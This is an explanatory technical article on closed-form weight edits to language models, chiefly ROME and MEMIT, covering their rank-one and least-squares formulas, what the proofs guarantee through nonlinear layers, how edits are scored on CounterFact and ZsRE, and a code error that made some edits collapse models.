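# Closed-form weight edits and what their guarantees cover in nonlinear networks

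## Linear maps inside nonlinear networks, and three kinds of guarantee

A closed-form weight edit changes a trained neural network without further training. It uses a formula to compute a change to one or a few of the network's weight matrices, then adds that change to them. The usual target is a language model that gives a wrong or outdated fact. Retraining the whole model is expensive, and further training on one corrected sentence can disturb unrelated answers. Researchers also use closed-form edits to remove things, such as a concept from a model's internal vectors or a style from an image generator.

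These methods come with proofs, which is unusual for techniques that alter neural networks. But each proof is about a matrix, which is a linear map inside a nonlinear network. Some kinds of statement about the matrix carry over fully to the network's answers, while others hardly do.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector called its hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The model passes the hidden states through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, an older model that editing research still uses), and each layer adds two contributions to every hidden state.

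The first contribution comes from attention. The model compares a token with the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what those tokens carry. Then comes the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. If h is the hidden state with attention's contribution already in it, the block computes

m = W_out σ(W_in γ(h))

and adds m to h. The formula runs from the inside out. The normalisation γ brings the vector to a standard scale by dividing it by its own spread. The matrix W_in turns the result into a longer vector, typically four times as long, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The activation function σ then acts on each entry alone. A simple example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Finally W_out brings the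 vector back to its ordinary length. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

A map is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs. W_out is linear. Normalisation is nonlinear because doubling a vector leaves its normalised form unchanged. ReLU is nonlinear because ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0. Attention is nonlinear because its weights depend on the vectors it mixes. So the text goes through nonlinear steps before it reaches W_out, and the output of W_out goes through many more before it becomes an answer.

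### Keys, values and the formula

Editing researchers call the vector that enters W_out a key, k = σ(W_in γ(h)), and the vector that comes out a value, v = W_out k. The terms come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), where each neuron has its own key, a pattern that it detects, and its own value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method ROME, instead treats the whole vector entering W_out as one key. Under this interpretation, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" represents the building, and the value holds what the model recalls about it.

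On this view, W_out is a lookup table compressed into a matrix. The keys form the columns of a matrix K, and the values they should return form the columns of V. The least-squares solution is the W that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of WK − V. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equation, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, so W = VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹ whenever the inverse exists. This solution is called "closed form" because the formula gives W directly, without a training loop or learning rate.

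An edit asks for less than a whole new table. One key k should return a new value v, and W should otherwise change as little as possible. Call the change D. Each row of D must then have a fixed product with k, and the shortest vector with a given product points along k itself. This gives

D = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which is one column vector times one row vector, a rank-one update. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, analyse sequential editing with exactly this formula. ROME uses a refined version that also takes account of which keys are common in ordinary text.

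The formula requires a value vector v, which the linear algebra does not supply. Meng and colleagues search for v by gradient descent, adjusting only the vector, not the weights, until the model outputs the new answer. "Closed-form" therefore refers to the step that writes v into the matrix. Whether v makes the model output the right answer depends on the later layers.

The last tool is a projection, a matrix P that deletes a vector's components in some directions and keeps the rest. Applying P twice therefore gives the same result as applying it once. If P deletes the directions of certain keys, the change DP has no effect on those keys.

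### An edit small enough to check by hand

Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. We want to edit W so that it returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0). Since v − Wk = (−1, 1) and kᵀk = 1, the update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the edited matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose a unit in a later layer computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) from the value (x₁, x₂).

| Key | Value before | Value after | Later unit before | Later unit after |
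|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |

The edit maps k to v as intended, but it also changes the output for the third key. For any other key q, the output changes by Dq = (v − Wk)(kᵀq)/(kᵀk), so the size of the change depends on how much q overlaps with k. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k, so its output does not change. The third key, (0.6, 0.8), has an overlap of 0.6, and after the edit the later unit responds to it more strongly than to the edited key.

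Projection can protect that third key. Removing its direction from the update, then rescaling so that (1, 0) still returns (0, 1), makes W′ the matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). Now (0.6, 0.8) keeps its value exactly. But (0, 1), which the plain update left unchanged, returns (0.75, 0.25), and the later unit falls from 0.5 to 0 for that key. In two dimensions, no edit can protect both keys, because a matrix change that is zero on two independent keys is zero everywhere. Real key spaces have thousands of dimensions, so an edit can protect more independent keys, though still a finite number.

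### What survives the later layers

If an edit leaves a key's value exactly unchanged, every later function receives the same input and returns the same output, however nonlinear it is. This holds without any knowledge of the later layers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses null-space projection to aim for this kind of guarantee on a large sample of preserved keys. Because the edited matrix is linear, exact equality on a set of keys extends to every weighted sum of them.

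Every token of a prompt passes through the edited matrix, and attention lets later tokens read from earlier ones, so the model's answer is certain to stay the same only if the edit preserves the values of all the prompt's keys. If several layers are edited, the same argument applies layer by layer, because an unchanged output from one layer gives unchanged keys at the next. The list contains key vectors, not sentences, so a reworded question about the same subject can produce a somewhat different key. If that key lies outside the list's span, the guarantee does not cover it.

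Many edits come with a weaker guarantee, that the average error is small. ROME's refined version of the formula minimises the average of ‖W′q − Wq‖² over keys q from ordinary text, subject to the new fact being in place. The plain version minimises only the size of the change to W. The average error can be small even when the edit has a large effect on a few texts. In the 2×2 example, if 99 texts produce the key (0, 1) and one produces (0.6, 0.8), the average squared error of the plain update is 0.0072, but the later unit still jumps from 0 to 0.9 on that one text.

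To bound what later layers do with an error, one uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for two inputs are never more than L times as far apart as the inputs. When functions run one after another their constants multiply, so if f stands for all n later steps,

‖f(W′q) − f(Wq)‖ ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ · ‖W′q − Wq‖

where, for a whole prompt, the distances run over all its tokens together. In the example the later unit has constant √2. The value for (0.6, 0.8) moved by 0.85, so the bound is 1.2, and the actual change was 0.9. For (0.2, 0.1) the bound is 0.4 and the actual change was nothing at all, since the unit was off before and after.

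The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants limits how much a network can amplify a change. With 30 layers that each have constant 1.1, the product is about 17, and with constant 2 it is about a billion. This bound is loose because each constant describes the worst pair of inputs for its own layer, and the product assumes that every layer receives its worst case from the layer before. Normalisation loosens it further because it divides by a vector's spread, so its constant depends on the smallest spread that could arise, even if it never does. The bound is correct but nearly useless for predicting errors in a deep network, since it allows them to grow without showing that they do. A small change can also flip the top answer when two candidates are almost tied.

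Liu and colleagues recorded a model's hidden representations of 1,000 factual prompts at the edited layer, before editing and after 100 and 500 edits with MEMIT, a method for writing many facts. None of the prompts had been used in the editing. The representations shifted and spread out, much more after 500 edits than after 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers then fail because they receive inputs unlike those in training. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from the models' falling scores, since the representations were measured only at the edited layer.

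Their algebra also explains why a series of edits, each the smallest possible, can add up to a large change. Under the rank-one formula the sum of squared entries of the matrix obeys

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

In the 2×2 example, both values have length 1, and the sum is 2 before and after the edit. In the language models that Liu and colleagues edited, the new values were longer than the old ones on average, and they got longer as the matrix norm grew, so the norm rose roughly exponentially with the number of edits.

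A third type of guarantee applies to a population of vectors but not to any single vector. Linear concept erasure, whose best-known method is LEACE, gives guarantees of this kind. It prevents linear predictors from recovering the concept, but the next feed-forward block is nonlinear and may still recover it. For example, suppose a representation is a single number x, which is +1 or −1 equally often for texts of class A and always 0 for texts of class B. Both classes have mean 0, so any linear score ax + b averages b on both, and any further linear map keeps the means equal. Two ReLU units can still separate the classes, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, which is 1 for every text in A and 0 for every text in B. If the two whole distributions were equal, they would stay equal under any later function, but equal means are a much weaker condition.

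### How researchers score an edit

The proofs cover only the matrix, so the edit's effect on the whole network has to be tested. These tests commonly use three scores. Efficacy measures whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it, generalisation measures whether it works on rewordings of that prompt, and specificity measures whether the model's answers to prompts about other subjects stay the same. Most of the prompts come from two test sets.

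CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to write into the model. False facts make the test harder because the model initially gives them a low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The editing prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and the rewordings include "Gazi University is headquartered in". Ten neighbourhood prompts are about other institutions that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society.

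ZsRE is an older question-answering dataset in which the facts to insert are true. A sample record asks in what year the Panzer 58 was commissioned (1958), adds a reworded version of the question, and tests specificity with a question on an unrelated topic. Meng and colleagues found that the specificity score is hardly sensitive to damage: GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with any of seven methods. The overlap formula suggests that this is because an edit should spill over mostly onto keys that resemble the edited one, and the key for a random topic seldom does. For CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, Meng and colleagues deliberately chose subjects likely to lie close to the edited one.

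The two sets also count success differently. On CounterFact, an edit has efficacy if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Glasgow must be more probable than Ankara, even if some third word is more probable than both. Generalisation applies the same comparison to the rewordings. Specificity reverses it for the neighbourhood prompts, where Ankara must be more probable than Glasgow. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, defines the scores in the same way. (The appendix to *AlphaEdit* reverses the specificity inequality, evidently by mistake, since its unedited Llama 3 scores 89% on specificity.) ZsRE supplies no old answer to compare with, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points out, so its scores depend on whether the model's output matches the target.

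A score of about 50% on CounterFact can therefore reflect chance. An unedited model's efficacy score is far lower because it usually gives the true object a higher probability than the new one; Meng and colleagues measured 22.2% for GPT-2 XL. A model that can no longer distinguish the two objects gives the new one the higher probability about half the time, so its efficacy score rises. Liu and colleagues ran editors through the full test sets on Llama 3 8B, one edit at a time, with 20,877 edits for CounterFact and, separately, 19,086 for ZsRE. PRUNE and RECT in the table are later methods designed to limit the damage from repeated edits.

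| Llama 3 8B | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.18% | 9.39% | 89.79% | 36.11% |
| MEMIT | 50.95% | 50.95% | 49.05% | 0.95% |
| PRUNE | 49.88% | 49.87% | 50.13% | 0.00% |
| RECT | 49.91% | 49.91% | 50.09% | 0.00% |

In the three edited rows, efficacy and generalisation are nearly equal, and specificity is about 100 minus either score. We would expect this pattern from a model that ranks Glasgow and Ankara the same way whatever the prompt. The collapse is clear in the ZsRE column, where lucky comparisons can't raise the score.

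Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, scored the same edited models both by comparing probabilities and by checking the top answer. After 3,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the new object was more probable than the old one on 50.37% of reworded CounterFact prompts, but was the model's top answer on 0% of them. MEMIT also had the highest specificity of the methods compared, 81.62%, although the correct object was the model's top answer on none of the neighbourhood prompts. The two scores also differ for models that still work. With AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, generalisation was 88.05% by comparison of probabilities and 46.23% by top answer.

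Even a test of whether the model produces the target answer can overstate an edit's success. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, describe the usual procedure. The tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token, stops at the length of that answer, and scores the share of next-token predictions that match. A mistake at the second word lowers the score only by that word's share, because the tester supplies the correct word before the model continues. Nonsense after the end of the answer doesn't affect the score. When they let the models write freely and had another language model judge the answers, average efficacy on ZsRE, over six editing methods and three models with one edit at a time, fell from 95.6% to 43.8%. Closed-form methods fell less than that average. A corrected version of ROME on Llama 3 8B went from 99.6% to 82.0%.

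Whether an edit works also depends on the form of the prompt. ZsRE uses questions to edit facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested whether GPT-2 XL, edited with ROME on these questions, could then complete a plain sentence with the same fact, and found that it could not in 70% of cases.

Later papers have moved towards stricter scores. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) requires the edited answer to be the model's top answer on CounterFact as well, and *SUIT* (2025) checks generated text for an exact match. *Moir* (2026) averages accuracy over the tokens of the answer, so an answer with half its tokens right gets half the credit. All three call the result "efficacy", so figures from different papers can't be compared without checking which score each one uses.

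## ROME: rewriting one fact with a rank-one update

ROME (rank-one model editing) changes one fact in a language model by changing one matrix. In Meng and colleagues' example, GPT-2 XL correctly places the Space Needle in Seattle, and the edit makes it answer "Paris" instead. The method picks a layer, computes a key for the subject, and searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer. It then writes the key-value pair into that layer's output matrix W_out (W below), which is the only step that comes with a proof.

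### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on one prompt. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter stores every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third run, the experimenter adds the same noise but restores the clean hidden state at one token and one layer, then lets the computation continue. If the probability recovers, that state carried information about the answer.

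Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring clean states just before the answer recovered much of that probability, as one would expect. A second, less expected site was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single clean state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and of attention separately. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

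The feed-forward figure comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single block's output had almost no effect. ROME nevertheless edits a single layer. To justify this, Meng and colleagues conjecture that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact, and they chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48. Some names also differ from the average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric", but ROME always edits at the last token of the name.

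### The key and the search for a value

The key at the last token of the subject depends on the text before the subject, so Meng and colleagues put short random texts in front of the subject and average the resulting keys into one vector, k*. They report using 50 such prefixes in the main text but 20 in the appendix. Without the prefixes, the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

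Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text after the subject can't affect the subject's key. Every prompt that opens with "The Space Needle" therefore produces the same key at "Needle", whether the rest of the prompt is about the city or the height. The new value applies to all of these prompts, so it must add the new location while preserving the other information the model retrieves about the building.

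To find such a value, ROME takes a trial vector z, substitutes it for the feed-forward output at the last subject token, and runs the rest of the model. It then adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce the loss

L(z) = average of −log P_z(new object | prefix + prompt) + λ · KL(P_z ‖ P)

where P_z is the model with z substituted, P is the unmodified model, and the average runs over the random prefixes. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second, weighted by a constant λ, compares how the two models continue the phrase "Space Needle is a". KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are equal. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss reaches 0.05. Since neither term can be negative, an early stop means that the new object's probability, as a geometric mean over the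 prefixed prompts, is at least 95%. The best z becomes v*.

Each step of this search runs z forward through the 30 layers after layer 18, including their attention, activation functions and normalisation, and backpropagates derivatives through them. The search is the only part of ROME that accounts for these nonlinear layers, and no theorem guarantees that a suitable value exists, that 20 steps will find it, or that it will work on prompts not used in the search. The second loss term, for example, checks only one phrase. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model's output described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. They call this "essence drift".

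### Deriving the update

Once k* and v* are fixed, ROME finds the edited matrix Ŵ = W + D by linear algebra. The edit D must satisfy Dk* = r, where r = v* − Wk* is the required change in value. Of the matrices that satisfy this, ROME chooses the one that minimises the average of ‖Dq‖² over keys q from ordinary text.

That average depends on the keys only through their second-moment matrix C, the average of qqᵀ. The entry in row i and column j of C is the average product of a key's i-th and j-th entries, so C records which directions of key space ordinary text uses and how heavily. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken from all the tokens of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. The average squared change is then tr(DCDᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To minimise it under the constraint, introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers and look for the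 stationary point of

½ tr(DCDᵀ) − Λᵀ(Dk* − r)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives DC = Λk*ᵀ. If C has an inverse, then D = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, because C is symmetric. This is a column times a row, so the best change of any rank turns out to have rank one. Putting it into the constraint gives Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = r, in which (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number. Hence

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

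The cost is a convex function of D, so this stationary point is the minimum.

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula slightly differently. They assume that W is already the least-squares solution for some table of stored keys and values, add the new pair as a constraint, and subtract one normal equation from the other. However, training is not guaranteed to produce such a W. The derivation in the appendix of *CoRect* (2026) starts from the average change in values, as above, and holds for any W.

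If C were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the plain rank-one update of the previous section. In general, C⁻¹ reduces the update's effect along key directions that are common in ordinary text. Take the 2×2 example again, with W the identity, k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1), and suppose that 99 texts in 100 produce the key (0.6, 0.8) and one produces (0, 1). The row that multiplies r was (1, 0) in the plain update and is now about (1, −0.74). The value of the common key moves by 0.013 instead of 0.85, and the average squared change drops from 0.71 to 0.011. However, the value of the rare key (0, 1), which the plain update left unchanged, now moves by 1.04, to about (0.74, 0.26), and the later unit in that example falls from 0.5 to 0.

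### What the proof covers

The algebra shows that the edited matrix returns exactly v* for k*. It also shows that no other matrix meeting this condition causes a smaller mean squared change in the values of ordinary keys. This minimum change is ‖r‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), so an edit affects those values little when the subject's value needs only a small change or when its key points in a direction that is rare among ordinary keys.

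But the minimum is never zero. If C is invertible, the sampled keys span the whole key space, so any nonzero D changes the value of some of them. The value for an individual key q changes by r · (k*ᵀC⁻¹q) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and the theorem puts no useful limit on this change when q is rare in Wikipedia and resembles k*.

The exact part of the guarantee covers only k*, which is an average over prefixed prompts, so no real prompt need produce it. Because Ŵ is linear, its outputs for these prompts average to v*, but any one of them can differ from v*. The search tested v* itself in every prompt, and the later layers are nonlinear, so a correct average does not ensure the right answer in any of them. The search also changed the output at only one token, whereas the edited matrix processes every token of every text.

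ROME minimizes the average change in the values a matrix returns for ordinary keys, not the change in its weights, so an edit can still be the most prominent feature of the edited matrix. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used singular value decomposition to split edited matrices into rank-one pieces ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the largest piece pointed almost exactly along ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several large pieces. Deleting the 11 largest pieces restored GPT-2 XL's original answer for 94% of edits.

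### The original results

ROME's scores looked very good in 2022, when Meng and colleagues compared the method with fine-tuning a single layer. They edited one CounterFact fact at a time, starting from the original model each time.

| CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
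| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but also applied it to the neighbours, which ROME mostly left unchanged. These results compare two probabilities, and the size of the gap between them is more informative. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on the editing prompt and by 62.7 on rewordings. A smaller gap on rewordings is expected if they produce somewhat different keys. On ZsRE, ROME's efficacy was 99.8%, against 99.6% for fine-tuning and between 65.5% and 99.4% for five other editors.

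The generated text was sometimes impressive. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby. Fifteen volunteers compared samples from 50 edits and were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text consistent with the new fact than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, which the automatic scores had not shown. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way of maintaining them.

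The formula can also work outside transformers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied it to Mamba, a recurrent language model with no attention and no separate feed-forward blocks. ROME scored well in Mamba over a range of early and middle layers, and with any of three different matrices.

### Does tracing find the best layer?

Meng and colleagues tested ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL and found that generalisation peaked at the 18th, in the region that tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation of the tracing result. But both measurements were averaged over many facts, and the averages can peak at the same layer even if the tracing results for individual facts are unrelated to how well edits to those facts generalise.

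In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best where its tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

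A ceiling effect explains part of this result. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain in probability at every layer tested except the last, which left little variance for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the failures at the last layer. But the ceiling can't explain all of it, because Hase and colleagues got the same result when they measured success by generalisation or specificity, and when they used GPT-2 XL, ZsRE or other editing methods. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, by training the model to give the correct answer to a noisy prompt, tracing explained only 3% more of the variance.

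Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. This agrees quite well with the original conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable, but it removes the reason for using tracing to choose among them. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

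Later work mostly supports them. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed one fact, the Eiffel Tower's location, at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing matched the best editing layers closely in one of these models (a correlation of 0.98) and weakly in another (0.33).

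Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a repaired version of ROME to look for the one layer that works best across a whole dataset. On WikiBio, a set of longer biographical texts, the layer chosen by tracing gave GPT-2 XL an efficacy of 0.689. The best fixed layer gave 0.826, but they picked it on the test data. A layer chosen from gradients on separate data, which is a fairer comparison, gave 0.748. On CounterFact the gap between gradients and tracing was smaller, 0.959 against 0.942. Tracing beat a random choice of layer but was a poor guide compared with trying the layers out.

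The choice of layer affects accuracy on reworded prompts more than on the editing prompt. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J at different depths. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered efficacy on CounterFact only from 100% to 94%, but in a separate test, accuracy on reworded questions fell from 92.5% to 31.7%. He and colleagues attribute this fall to changes in the subject's key. In deeper layers, the key in a reworded prompt drifts away from the key in the original prompt, so the rank-one update has less effect on it. An edit at layer 20 can therefore satisfy its constraint exactly and still fail on most reworded questions.

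### Models that collapse after one edit

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) found that a single ROME edit could break a model. For example, adding the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter made GPT-J produce meaningless text.

Running a full set of benchmarks after each of thousands of edits would take too long, so Yang and colleagues used perplexity to detect collapse. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. A model with a perplexity of 50 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They applied each CounterFact edit separately to a fresh copy of the model, measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences, and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. They then tested the worst model of each kind on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options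 per question.

| | Edits that caused collapse | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, worst edit | PIQA, original | PIQA, worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 | 179,838 | 70.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50 | 184,391 | 75.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 37 | 7,751 | 78.5% | 50.9% |

Guessing scores 50% on PIQA, so these models had lost practically all of the ability it tests. Fewer than 0.4% of CounterFact's records caused a collapse, and none of ZsRE's did. At that rate, the 7,500 edits in the original GPT-2 XL test would include about 26 collapses, too few to noticeably change an average, which largely explains why nobody had noticed them.

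The usual scores can also miss a collapse even when they are computed on the collapsed model. After an edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Apple's program Motion, GPT-2 XL passed its specificity check and had a normal fluency score, which only measures repetition, although its perplexity was 6,275. A harmless edit about Vanderbilt University failed the specificity check but left perplexity at 68.

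For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly every edit that caused collapse was a single common word, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada", at the very start of the prompt. Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 1,392 new edits of this type, and 469 of them made GPT-2 XL collapse.

An abnormally large update is a second warning sign. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, plotted the size of the update matrix for 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J and found that edits with abnormally large updates formed a distinct cluster. An editor can check the update's size before changing the model, without any test sentences.

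### A mismatch between the formula and the code

Gupta and colleagues first looked for the cause of the large updates in ROME's objective and found none there. Then they read the code. ROME's published program did not compute the formula in the paper. It used the averaged key k* in some places and in others the key of the bare prompt without any prefix, here written k°:

D_code = (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk°)

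Multiplying the edited matrix by k° shows that it still returns exactly v* for that key. The editing prompt therefore worked as before, and an efficacy test could not reveal the error. However, the program no longer minimised the damage to other keys. The denominator in the correct formula, k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, is positive for any nonzero key, but with two different keys it can come arbitrarily close to zero, making the update grow without limit.

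*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently found the same error and measured its effect. In GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that caused collapse. The numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

They also worked out why so few edits triggered it. The first token of a text has nothing before it to attend to, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key is very different from those of later tokens. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, first-token keys lay 0.58 from their common centre on average, against 13.9 for later tokens. If the subject is the first word, k° is one of these unusual keys, while k*, computed with text in front of the subject, is an ordinary one. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral are protected because they put a special start token before every text. When Yang and colleagues removed that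 token, these models collapsed on the same edits. The 21 collapses in Llama 2 follow a different, unexplained pattern, in which most subjects end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr."

The fix is to use the same key throughout. Gupta and colleagues call the version with the averaged key r-ROME and the version with the bare key p-ROME. They applied the same 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first separately and then one after another.

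| GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| p-ROME, separate edits | 99.9% | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| Original code, edits in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| r-ROME, edits in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| p-ROME, edits in sequence | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% |

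The sudden collapses disappeared. Separate edits also improved on GPT-J but not on GPT-2 XL, where r-ROME scored 89.2 overall and the original code scored 89.4. The choice between the two keys mattered more there, since p-ROME generalised to 88.7% of rewordings and r-ROME to 95.8%.

The repair does not make the difficult facts editable. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, GPT-2 XL's perplexity stayed normal on the 77 edits that had destroyed it, but only 5% of those edits took effect. The figure was 31% for GPT-J and 19% for Llama 2. The theorem now held for k*, but the test prompts began with the subject and so produced k°. A user who typed the plain question would therefore usually still get the old answer. Adding a random prefix to each test prompt raised efficacy to 100% for both GPT models and 91% for Llama 2, but generalisation stayed low, at 17% for GPT-2 XL.

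The slower damage also remained. After 5,000 sequential edits, r-ROME's specificity was 59.5%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and the updates kept growing as edits accumulated. Gupta and colleagues describe this as an inherent limitation of ROME. Each update minimises the average damage of one edit, but the formula has no term that protects previously written facts.

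## MEMIT: many facts spread over several layers

MEMIT (mass-editing memory in a transformer) writes thousands of facts into a language model in one operation. As in ROME, each fact has a key at the last token of its subject, and gradient descent finds a target vector that makes the model give the new answer. But MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares compromise and divides each change among several layers. The compromise is provably optimal within one layer, but the proof doesn't cover the division among layers, which relies on an assumption that is only roughly true.

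### The batch formula

Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of V₁ the values they should return. The gap between the wanted and the current values is R = V₁ − WK₁, with one column per fact. K₀ holds the preserved keys, a sample from ordinary text. MEMIT chooses the change D that minimises

‖DK₁ − R‖² + λ‖DK₀‖²

The first term is the remaining error on the new facts. The second is the change in the values of the preserved keys, weighted by λ. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives (DK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λDK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, and therefore

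D = RK₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* derives this from the same assumption about W as the ROME paper and estimates K₀K₀ᵀ the same way, from 100,000 keys of Wikipedia text. By default, it gives these keys the total weight of 15,000 average keys, so λ is 0.15 in the notation used here.

Some later papers restate the method without K₀. *CaseEdit* (2025), for example, uses a plain penalty λ‖D‖² as the second term, which would protect every direction of key space equally, whether or not ordinary text produces keys in that direction.

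For a single fact with key k and gap r, let s = kᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k. MEMIT's change is then ROME's change multiplied by s/(1 + s), so it has the same direction but closes only that fraction of the gap. The fraction is close to 1 if k points in a direction that is rare in ordinary text, and smaller if the direction is common.

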